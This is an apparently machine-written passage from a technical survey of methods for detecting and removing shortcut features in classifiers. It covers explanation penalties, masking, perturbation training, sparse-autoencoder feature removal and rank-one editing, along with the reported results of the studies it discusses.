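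Like MaskTune, this method steers training away from the strongest features without first judging whether the model should use them, but it keeps every model. In case B, the first filter relies on the password request and the second on the footer. An expert can keep the first filter, whereas a developer who deletes the strongest feature is left with the second. The penalty also leaves the inputs intact, so there is no removed region whose shape could reveal the label. But the penalised features are still in the data, and a network can start relying on them again, as happened with the grey squares.

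The method can also fail when the first network uses every feature. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example with two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature is enough to separate the classes, but the first network draws a diagonal boundary that uses both. The mask then covers both features, so it does not push the next network to differ from the first. Ross instead trains the networks together and penalises the squared cosine similarity of their gradients v and w, (v·w)²/((v·v)(w·w)), which is 0 when the gradients are at right angles. With this penalty, the two networks in the example use one feature each.

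### Penalising a pattern or removing it from the data

Adding a penalty during training and changing the training data both require someone to mark the unwanted pattern. A penalty also requires a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees, whereas a developer can change the data for any kind of model. Penalties, deletion and counterexamples can still be used when the shortcut matches the label in every training example, but reweighting can't, because it requires examples in which the shortcut fails.

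Deleting a pattern from both the training data and new inputs guarantees that the model can't use it, as long as no traces remain. The penalty gives no such guarantee, because it controls the gradient only at the training examples. Suppose x is 1 if a message has the footer and 0 if it doesn't, and a filter's output depends on the footer through 3x² − 2x³. The slope, 6x(1 − x), is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero even though adding the footer raises the output from 0 to 1. A counterexample would expose this dependence, since the filter would have to give the same label with and without the footer. The problem can't arise in a linear model, because a zero gradient means a zero weight. Neither method helps with a second shortcut that nobody has marked, like the header tag in case C.

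A developer changes the data only once, though added counterexamples make training longer. A penalty requires computing the input gradients and their derivatives at every training step. Gradients are fast enough to compute this often. Ross and colleagues needed 0.000045 seconds to compute one for a decoy digit, compared with 1.54 seconds for a LIME explanation. People's time may cost more than the computation. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, quote prices of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box on it.

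Tao and Shokri, citing earlier work, argue that removing a known shortcut from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising it. Their own experiments show that the penalty often fails to help on small datasets of simple shapes. A gradient penalty beat ordinary training in only five of 14 comparisons on new shapes that followed the same rule as the training shapes. They suggest that the two parts of the loss can push the weights in opposite directions, and that discouraging wrong reasons doesn't teach a network the right one. However, these 14 comparisons involved no planted shortcut, so the penalty had little to correct.

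### Training on perturbed inputs

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, make the weakness of local gradients their main argument against penalties. They keep the mask but use it to change the inputs during training. For an input x with label y and mask m, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and the maximum is over all changes ε no larger than a set limit in any feature. The model has to classify the input correctly even after the most damaging change to the irrelevant features. This resembles adding counterexamples, except that the training procedure makes new ones at each step and looks for the hardest.

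Finding the exact maximum loss over all allowed changes is usually impossible. The simplest substitute is to use random noise. A stronger one is to take several small steps in the direction that increases the loss. For small networks, interval bounds can give an upper limit on the maximum loss.

Heo and colleagues support the argument with a proof for a family of smooth random functions. If training only forces the gradient of an irrelevant feature to zero at the training points, the output can still change in proportion to a change in that feature, unless the function is very smooth overall. Strong smoothing may also prevent the model from learning the relevant features well. They also prove that training on perturbed inputs puts an upper limit on the change in output, and that this limit shrinks as the perturbations cover more of the possible inputs. In a two-dimensional example, the boundary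 of a penalised network was correct near each training point but curved in between, and it straightened only with strong weight decay.

Perturbation has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus an error of variance 1/K. Training adds random noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. A linear model can average these features to cancel the noise, and gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, that weight is 50% for 10 irrelevant features and 99% for 1,000.

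The experiments fit both arguments. Unlike the decoy digits of Ross and colleagues, each decoy image here has a digit in one half and a colour that reveals the label in the other, and the halves randomly swap places. In the leaf photographs, the shortcut is the background behind healthy and diseased leaves. In the skin photographs, it is a coloured patch that appears next to about half of the harmless lesions.

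| Training | Decoy digits, average | Decoy digits, worst group | Leaves, worst group | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case changes, by small steps | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Small steps and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

(Accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds. For the digits and leaves, the groups are the classes.)

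Training against worst-case changes worked better than the penalty on the leaves and the skin lesions. On the decoy digits, where half the image is irrelevant, the penalty had the higher average accuracy, and combining the two methods worked far better than either alone. The combination may have helped because the penalised network had very small gradients on the colour but also fairly small ones on the digit, while the network trained with interval bounds used the digit more but still responded to the colour.

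These figures probably make the perturbation methods look somewhat better than they are. The leaf test replaces the background with a constant colour, which is close to the inputs those methods use in training. For the decoy digits, Heo and colleagues also chose the settings on validation images where the colour indicated the wrong digit, and many developers have no such images.

On the skin lesions, the combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. That could make the classifier worse for screening, even though worst-group accuracy improved.

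### A penalty that follows the training process

*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) keeps the penalty but bases the explanation on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were slightly different. The full calculation inverts a very large matrix of second derivatives. The method leaves this matrix out and keeps the part that measures how a change in each input feature would alter the training update. It multiplies this by the input gradient and penalises the square of the product on the marked features.

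On decoy digits, the new penalty corrected the network in fewer passes through the data than the original penalty did, but a full run took 9 minutes instead of 7. The new penalty's strength seems difficult to set, since Shao and colleagues used 10,000,000 in one experiment on photographs and 0.0001 in another.

In the first of these experiments, the networks had to tell the horse photographs with source tags from dogs, and the second used leaves. To see which regions the networks relied on, Shao and colleagues scrambled either the region marked irrelevant or everything else. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

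| Test images | Standard training | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, marked region scrambled | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horses and dogs, only marked region intact | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Leaves, marked region scrambled | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaves, only marked region intact | 70 | 54 | 51 |

The influence penalty worked as intended on the leaves, where the network could no longer classify from the background and did better from the leaf alone. On the horses and dogs, the network made better use of the rest of the picture, but its accuracy with only the marked region intact rose from 74% to 76%. It could evidently still get the answer from that region, even though the heatmaps no longer highlighted the source tags. The original penalty reduced this ability more.

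### Guiding a network with boxes

Outlining every object exactly takes a lot of work. In 2023, Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether rough boxes around the objects are enough. They compared four penalties on two large collections of everyday photographs. The one they recommend most is based on the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

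score = Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺

Here M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, A⁺ is the positive part of each pixel's attribution, and the sums run over all pixels. Training maximises this score along with accuracy. Unlike some earlier penalties, it doesn't push the network to use the whole box, which always includes some background. Making the boxes up to 50% larger hardly changed the results.

On ordinary test photographs, improving focus usually lowered accuracy somewhat. Rao and colleagues expected this, because the backgrounds in those photographs are as informative as they were in training. Some networks improved on both. With boxes on only 25 photographs, or 1% of one training set, the share of attribution inside the box rose by up to 23 points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Applying the penalty to a middle layer instead of the input made training 1.7 times as fast, with similar gains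 in focus.

The shifted test used the version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. The groups cannot be balanced in this version because two of the four have no training images. With boxes on 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, averaged over four runs. The standard error of the gain is about 2.3 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise, but the network still misclassified 44% of these birds. The same penalty also helped when the task was to recognise the background and the bird was the shortcut, raising worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%.

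### Counterexamples, the penalty and a hybrid

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compare the two routes directly. They collected 1,830 photographs of single people, labelled male or female, and marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. They tested the gradient penalty, CAIPI (which adds counterexamples with altered backgrounds), and a hybrid of the two. In each round, they corrected five photographs that the network was either uncertain about or classified correctly with confidence.

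| Correction | Accuracy | Overlap of explanation and person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.58 | 0.316 |
| CAIPI, one copy, uncertain photographs | 75.42 | 0.343 |
| CAIPI, five copies, confident photographs | 66.10 | 0.502 |
| Penalty, most accurate setting | 72.35 | 0.356 |
| Hybrid, most accurate setting | 74.85 | 0.463 |

(Overlap runs from 0 to 1. The explanation method is Grad-CAM for CAIPI, and in the last two rows one built into the network.)

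Satriani and colleagues stress that CAIPI can improve accuracy, but the gain is about two of the 257 test photographs. Only two of the 22 settings they tried beat the uncorrected network, and each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so that could easily be luck. There is stronger evidence that correction made the networks focus more on the person, especially with CAIPI and the hybrid, but the corrected networks that did so most often classified less accurately.

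They also report that errors became more evenly split between men and women. Of the original network's errors, 53.8% were on women, compared with 52.0% after CAIPI with five copies of confident photographs. But that network made more errors overall, and the figures imply that they rose for both groups. On 257 photographs, errors increased from about 30 to 42 on men and from about 35 to 45 on women.

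The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the study can't show which method would do best on photographs with different backgrounds. The marked region also leaves out clothing, a likely shortcut, because it counts as part of the person.

### Constraining internal features

An input mask can mark a corner of an image as irrelevant, but not a property such as colour or gender, which is spread over many pixels or words. Some researchers therefore constrain the network's internal features instead.

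Tao and Shokri show the network what it should use by running each image through it twice, once in full and once with everything hidden except the region that justifies the label. An extra layer learns to make the internal features of the full image resemble those of the masked version. This step alternates with ordinary training so that the two goals don't compete within one update. Networks trained this way on 50 drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones averaged 77.2% accuracy at telling plain triangles from circles, compared with 61.6% for the gradient penalty and 58.7% for ordinary training. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 91.6%, 82.2% and 84.6%. The method also did best when the researchers added coloured or white squares as shortcuts, but they tested it only on small networks with two classes.

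Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead remove internal features that a person judges irrelevant. Their method, SHIFT, relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + error

Each vᵢ is a feature's fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. People can often interpret these features, while single neurons tend to respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

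Marks and colleagues used a small language model to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They estimated how much each internal feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and found 67 that mattered. They then read texts that activated each feature, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. As an optional step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the features still removed. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

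| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

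The retrained classifier came within 3 points of one trained on balanced data, even though it was trained without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining helped even though gender still predicted every label, presumably because the classifier had little information about gender left to learn from.

The people who judged the features had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the shortcut, so the result doesn't show whether someone would notice an unexpected shortcut. Marks and colleagues also don't report a control in which they removed 55 of the 67 features at random. The autoencoders miss 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and traces of a shortcut could remain in that missed portion.

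Later work has tried to improve parts of SHIFT. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for the task and reached 88.5% in the worst group, against 76.0% with ordinary ones. However, it chose the features using balanced labels, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reader with a language model. Scores with and without this check correlated at 0.81, so the check changed the comparison between autoencoders only moderately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer method for finding the relevant features needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

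Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted features while the model is learning a new task. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and records how its internal activations change. The developer then looks for the main directions of change, either directly or with a sparse autoencoder, and picks those that represent the unwanted concept. In a second fine-tuning run, the training procedure removes these directions from each activation h at the chosen layers:

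h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the only unwanted direction is (1, 0), an activation of (2, 4) becomes (0, 4). This is P-ClArC's formula, extended to several directions and with zero in place of the average for clean images. Like P-ClArC, it removes useful information along with the unwanted concept.

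## Why corrections fail and how that shows

A developer can suspect the right shortcut, mark what looks like the right part of the input, and still get a classifier that does no better in new settings. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied this problem on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They controlled the strength of the shortcut, so they could test the same corrections on data with and without it.

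### Chest X-rays with a built-in shortcut

In the first task, a network had to recognise an enlarged heart on X-rays from two imaging centres. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre and 90% of the healthy ones from the other. The test data reversed these proportions, so a network that had learned to recognise the centre would usually be wrong. In the second task, the disease was pneumonia and the shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the sick patients had one view in training and the other in testing. Viviano and colleagues also built a version of each dataset in which the disease was unrelated to centre or view.

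They measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged. It equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A network that follows a reversed shortcut can fall below 0.5 because it ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

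The corrections all used masks. For the heart, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the picture, where the two hospitals' images differed visibly. For pneumonia, it consisted of boxes around the signs of disease. The study compared five ways of using the masks:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image. The test images stay intact.
- GradMask penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two raw class scores.
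- The 2017 explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues does the same with log probabilities.
- ActDiff runs each image through the network twice, once intact and once with the outside shuffled, and penalises the distance between the two sets of internal features.
- An adversarial version trains a second network to tell those two sets apart, and trains the classifier to make this impossible.

| Training | Hospital, correlated | Hospital, uncorrelated | View, correlated | View, uncorrelated |
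|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

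(Test AUC, with averages and standard deviations over ten runs.)

On the view task, the uncorrected network ranked the healthy patient above the sick one in about 80% of pairs. Four of the five corrections raised its AUC by at least 0.29, although GradMask raised it only to about chance. The gains on the hospital task were much smaller. Masked training added 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.03.

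Without a correlation, there was no shortcut to remove, and the harm from the corrections became visible. Masked training lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.90 on the hospital task and from 0.76 to 0.50 on the view task. Part of the second drop may come from the masks themselves. Only the pictures with pneumonia have boxes, so unless the healthy pictures get similar masks, the pattern of shuffled pixels indicates the label in training but is missing in the test. ActDiff also did badly without a correlation. When Viviano and colleagues allowed its strength to go almost to zero, it matched the uncorrected network on the hospital task (0.93) but reached only 0.61 on the view task.

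The test was hardly fair to the 2017 penalty, which looks useless in these results. The search for its strength covered values from 0.0001 to 10 and selected 0.0001 on both correlated datasets, a value that practically switches the penalty off. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, although the two versions of the loss are not exactly comparable. The low AUC of 0.57 on the hospital task probably comes from other settings, such as a learning rate less than a tenth of the uncorrected network's.

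The search also used validation data with the reversed correlation, which many developers don't have. In a further test, Viviano and colleagues gave the validation data the same skew as the training data and set every penalty's strength to 1. Masked training still worked on the hospital task, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.64 for the uncorrected network. On the view task, ActDiff's AUC was 0.83 on the validation data but 0.33 on the test data, slightly worse than the uncorrected network's 0.37. ActDiff had previously scored 0.68 on the test data with a penalty strength of 1.6. Because the strength changed so little, most of the drop probably came from using validation data that shared the shortcut to decide when to stop training.

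### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Viviano and colleagues had expected the corrected networks to generalise better because their attributions would fall on the right anatomy. To check where the attributions fell, they selected the highest-scoring pixels in each image, taking the same number as the mask contained. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of them. This overlap is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share no pixels.

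On the correlated view data, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap (0.02, compared with 0.05 for the uncorrected network). GradMask raised the overlap to 0.08 but predicted no better than chance. On the hospital data, ActDiff and GradMask raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58 and 0.50, respectively, and both improved AUC a little. Masked training improved AUC most, but its overlap was only 0.38, and its average heatmap put even more weight on the patient's shoulder than the uncorrected network's did. Across individual runs, the researchers found no positive relation between overlap and AUC on either set of X-rays.

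A strong relation did appear in an artificial task, where the network had to count crosses and a small box in one corner revealed the answer. That shortcut was confined to the corner, well away from the crosses. Differences between hospitals or views can affect the whole image, so moving the attributions inside a mask does not necessarily stop the network from using those differences.

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that heatmaps can diagnose poor generalisation. They caution, however, that they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts, and that corrections without masks might behave differently. They also point out that a network can learn to detect a texture inside the mask and then respond to a similar texture outside it. In their pneumonia results, even the uncorrected network trained without the view correlation had an overlap of only 0.10, so a low overlap is not in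 itself a sign of a shortcut.

### Shortcuts inside the region that is kept

Masked training left no intact edges in the training pictures, yet it reached only 0.77 on the hospital task, compared with 0.93 for standard training without the correlation. The network could evidently still use the hospital as a cue. The circle in the middle of the picture has the same brightness and contrast as the rest, which can differ between machines. Shuffling the pixels outside the circle doesn't help much either, because it changes their positions but not their values.

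A developer can test for this by training a small network to predict the hospital from the masked images. If the network succeeds, the masked images still contain the shortcut. The same test would work for clothing in the gender photographs described earlier.

Redrawing the mask won't help when the shortcut covers the same pixels as the core pattern. If the developer knows which hospital each image came from, balancing the hospitals within each label is a better remedy. The AUC of 0.93 roughly indicates what balancing could achieve, though the two test sets differ and balancing a skewed dataset would leave fewer images. If the shortcut is a property such as tint, the developer can alter that property in copies of the images or constrain the network's internal features.

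### Shortcuts the explanation never showed

All of this assumes that someone has noticed the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice one. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs.

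The test to confirm that a network relied on a signal was to add the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and count how often the prediction switched to the class linked to the signal. Networks whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the signal. Those whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class counted as normal.

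The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was present, but they often highlighted it for normal networks too. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is almost 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. On the hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal one. On the dogs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one. With the blurred background, no method reliably revealed the problem.

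Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. People unaware of a possible shortcut gave the faulty classifier a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. When the researchers told people about possible shortcuts, only TCAV led them to reject the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class, so it depends on someone thinking of the right concept.

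*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective after all, and proposes a way to score every type of explanation method on this task. The evaluation compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, which a developer with only one suspect model cannot do.

Some shortcuts have no location that a heatmap could mark. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained a network to answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many blue pentagons are left of the red circle. In the training data, every blue pentagon was on the correct side, so the network could ignore "left of" and count them all. It scored 100% on data like this and 49% when the grid also contained pentagons on the wrong side. One explanation method gave the relevant objects about 44% of the total attribution both for this network and for one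 that had learned the spatial relation. Another method gave them 69% for the first network and 62% for the second. The heatmaps mostly show which objects matter, while the first network's fault is that it doesn't check where those objects are.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend checking a suspected signal by computing attributions for the class it is linked to, on inputs that contain the signal. Their switching test is more direct because it measures the network's behaviour. For shortcuts that nobody suspects, the best available evidence is a poor result on data from a new source. Such a result can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause, and the developer can then examine how the new data differ from the old.

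### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can make a classifier worse on some inputs if another remains. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. A network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%. These two shortcuts are independent given the label, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of the images.

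Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects that tiny group and can hide a trade-off between the two shortcuts. Li and colleagues therefore also report how much accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is, and when both are. They found that many corrections reduced one gap and widened another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives an example from the same dataset. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples a first model got wrong, closed the background gap but widened the gap for the second object to 16.4 points.

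Unmanipulated photographs can also contain several shortcuts. ImageNet's pictures of cartons have Chinese characters on them, and Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to all of ImageNet's test pictures. A standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. A network trained on restyled pictures to make it rely less on texture gained 52 points on cartons. That fits the idea that reducing the network's reliance on texture made it rely more on the watermark, but its overall accuracy fell by less than the standard network's (17.3 points compared with 26.7), so the evidence is mixed.

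Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose the spam filter's training data contain a second shortcut, the hour of sending, which is right 90% of the time and independent of the other cues given the label. The footer shifts the log-odds by 2.9, the hour by 2.2 and the password request by 1.7. The table gives the total in favour of the correct label for messages where the password request is right. A negative total means an error.

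| Which shortcut misleads | Nothing removed | Footer removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Footer only | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Hour only | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Both | −3.4 | −0.5 | 1.7 |

Removing the footer, the stronger shortcut, fixes none of the groups the filter got wrong and makes it fail on one it got right. The filter gives the hour the same weight as before, but the footer no longer outweighs it when the hour is misleading. In Alavi's model, worst-group accuracy never falls as the developer removes more shortcuts, but here it stays at zero until both are removed.

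Real networks show a similar pattern. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Training on images with random backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A harder test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

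Shortcuts are also harder to find when a classifier relies on many of them. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely altered a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the raw score revealed all eight.

The developer should therefore define groups by every combination of the known shortcuts, report each group's accuracy, and correct the shortcuts together. Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains on images altered for each known type of shortcut and doesn't need labels for which images contain it. Neither approach covers unlisted shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing tests for known shortcuts doesn't show that a model uses relevant features.

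### Poor masks and faulty edits

A mask that includes background lets the network keep using that background, while a mask that leaves out part of the object removes useful information and raises the network's error even on familiar data. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, prove a version of both claims and test masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in pictures. In one example, the model's mask included the surroundings and left out the dogs.

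In one test, five trained classifiers were run on photographs with noise added everywhere outside a mask. On both collections of photographs, all five were more accurate with masks from a small network trained for the task than with masks from Segment Anything. This shows that the general-purpose masks left out useful features, but because the classifiers were already trained, the test doesn't measure how much harm such masks do when used in training.

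Their remedy, ALIGN, alternates between training the mask network and training the classifier. The mask network learns to keep the regions that make the classifier confident of the correct label and to hide the rest. The classifier learns to place its attributions inside the mask. ALIGN had the best accuracy on most parts of one standard benchmark. But a region that makes the classifier confident may be a shortcut. In case A, the mask network would mark the footer as relevant, and the classifier would then learn to rely on it more. Learned masks need checking as much as any others. Rao and colleagues' results with oversized boxes suggest that hand-drawn masks are safer when they are generous.

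Edited training images can contain similar errors. In some of the edited Waterbirds images, Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with a bird of the other class and kept the old label. When only the backgrounds were randomised, a 5% rate of these faulty edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network tolerated more faulty edits when both shortcuts were randomised.

An edit can also leave the shortcut untouched. When Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds dataset was 80.0% with these edits and 93.5% with exact ones.

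People should therefore inspect a random sample of the masks or edits before training. Alavi checks 50 edits of each kind, which caught the swapped birds at once because all 50 were wrong. A sample of 50 can miss rarer errors. Even if all 50 edits are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, and 5% was enough to do serious damage. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes a sample of about 300 edits, all of them correct.

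### New attributions, same behaviour

Training that penalises attributions can change the heatmap without fixing the predictions, as happened with GradMask on the view task and with the influence penalty on the horse photographs described earlier.

A falling penalty doesn't prove that the correction worked either. If a network divides both of its raw class scores by ten, the GradMask penalty falls to a tenth, but the ranking of the patients, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. The ordinary training loss discourages the lower confidence that results from smaller scores but doesn't rule it out.

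The switching test used by Adebayo and colleagues can show whether a correction reduced the network's reliance on a shortcut or only changed its heatmaps. If adding the shortcut to clean inputs switched 90% of predictions before the correction and still switches 88% afterward, the network still relies on the shortcut. The developer can then add those altered inputs to the training data as counterexamples, or train against larger changes to the marked features.

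### Too little retraining

A correction may also target the right pattern but stop too soon. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) planted a logo in half the training images of one CIFAR-10 class and 60% of those of one ImageNet class. They then fine-tuned the networks with 10 or 20 cleaned images and compared accuracy on that class with and without the logo. They did the same with the skin lesion images described earlier, using the coloured patch as the shortcut.

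| Correction | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, logo | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, logo | Skin, clean | Skin, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 100.0 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 images | 88.2 | 99.7 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 images | 89.0 | 99.6 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| P-ClArC, 20 images | 16.9 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 10.9 | — | — |
| Rank-one editing, 20 images (10 for skin) | 94.3 | 94.4 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

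(Accuracy in per cent.)

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the gap on CIFAR-10, from 5.6 points to 11.4 with 10 images and 10.7 with 20. On ImageNet, the gap stayed at 10.4 points while both accuracies fell by about 17 points. On the skin lesions, fine-tuning with 20 images reduced the gap from 26 points to 11.5, but clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The gap alone is a bad measure. With P-ClArC, it almost vanished on CIFAR-10 because the network could hardly recognise the class any more, with or without the logo.

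The number of images can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also planted the logo in images of other classes and gave these a false label, as an attacker might. On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected network then assigned 99.9% of test images with the logo to the attacker's class. After fine-tuning, this fell to 73.1% with one cleaned image, 30.1% with 10 and 13.2% with 20. Fine-tuning may need so few images here because the attacked network misclassifies images with the logo, so correct labels produce a large training signal. When the logo goes with the right label, the network is already correct on nearly all the images, so there are few errors to learn from.

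They also retrained only the last convolutional layer, so their results don't show whether the correction failed because they used too few images or retrained too few layers. In Alavi's experiment on pictures of cats and dogs with four shortcuts, a network trained from scratch reached 19.0% worst-group accuracy when only its last layer was retrained, and 71.3% when the whole network was. On Waterbirds with the added watermark, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 95.7% and 98.2%, respectively. Retraining the last layer is enough only if the earlier layers already represent the core pattern.

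A developer can find out by freezing those layers and training a new last layer on balanced data. If the classifier still does badly on the worst group, the developer should retrain more of the network or start again from random weights. The proportion of edited training data also matters. In Alavi's simulations, the classifier still gave weight to the shortcuts when only half of the training inputs were edited.

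For developers with very few cleaned examples, Yang and colleagues propose rank-one editing, which changes the weights of a chosen layer directly. They treat the layer as a matrix W that turns an incoming vector k (the key) into an outgoing vector v (the value). They take the key k\* from an image with the logo and the value v\* that the layer produces for the cleaned version of the same image. They then change the weights to

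W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

where C summarises the keys the layer normally receives and Λ is a vector chosen so that k\* now leads to a value close to v\*. An attribution method picks the layer where this change should help most, and the procedure repeats until the gap is small or overall accuracy has fallen too far. The results in the table are much better than those of fine-tuning. But the logos were artificial, each experiment corrected a single class, and the method needs matched pairs of images with and without a known shortcut.

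### Matching the result to the next check

Sometimes a correction changes nothing because the model never relied on the pattern. UNMASK's edits suggested this was true of opinion words in film reviews. The table lists this and other results with their likely causes. "Familiar data" means the in-distribution test.

| Observed result | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
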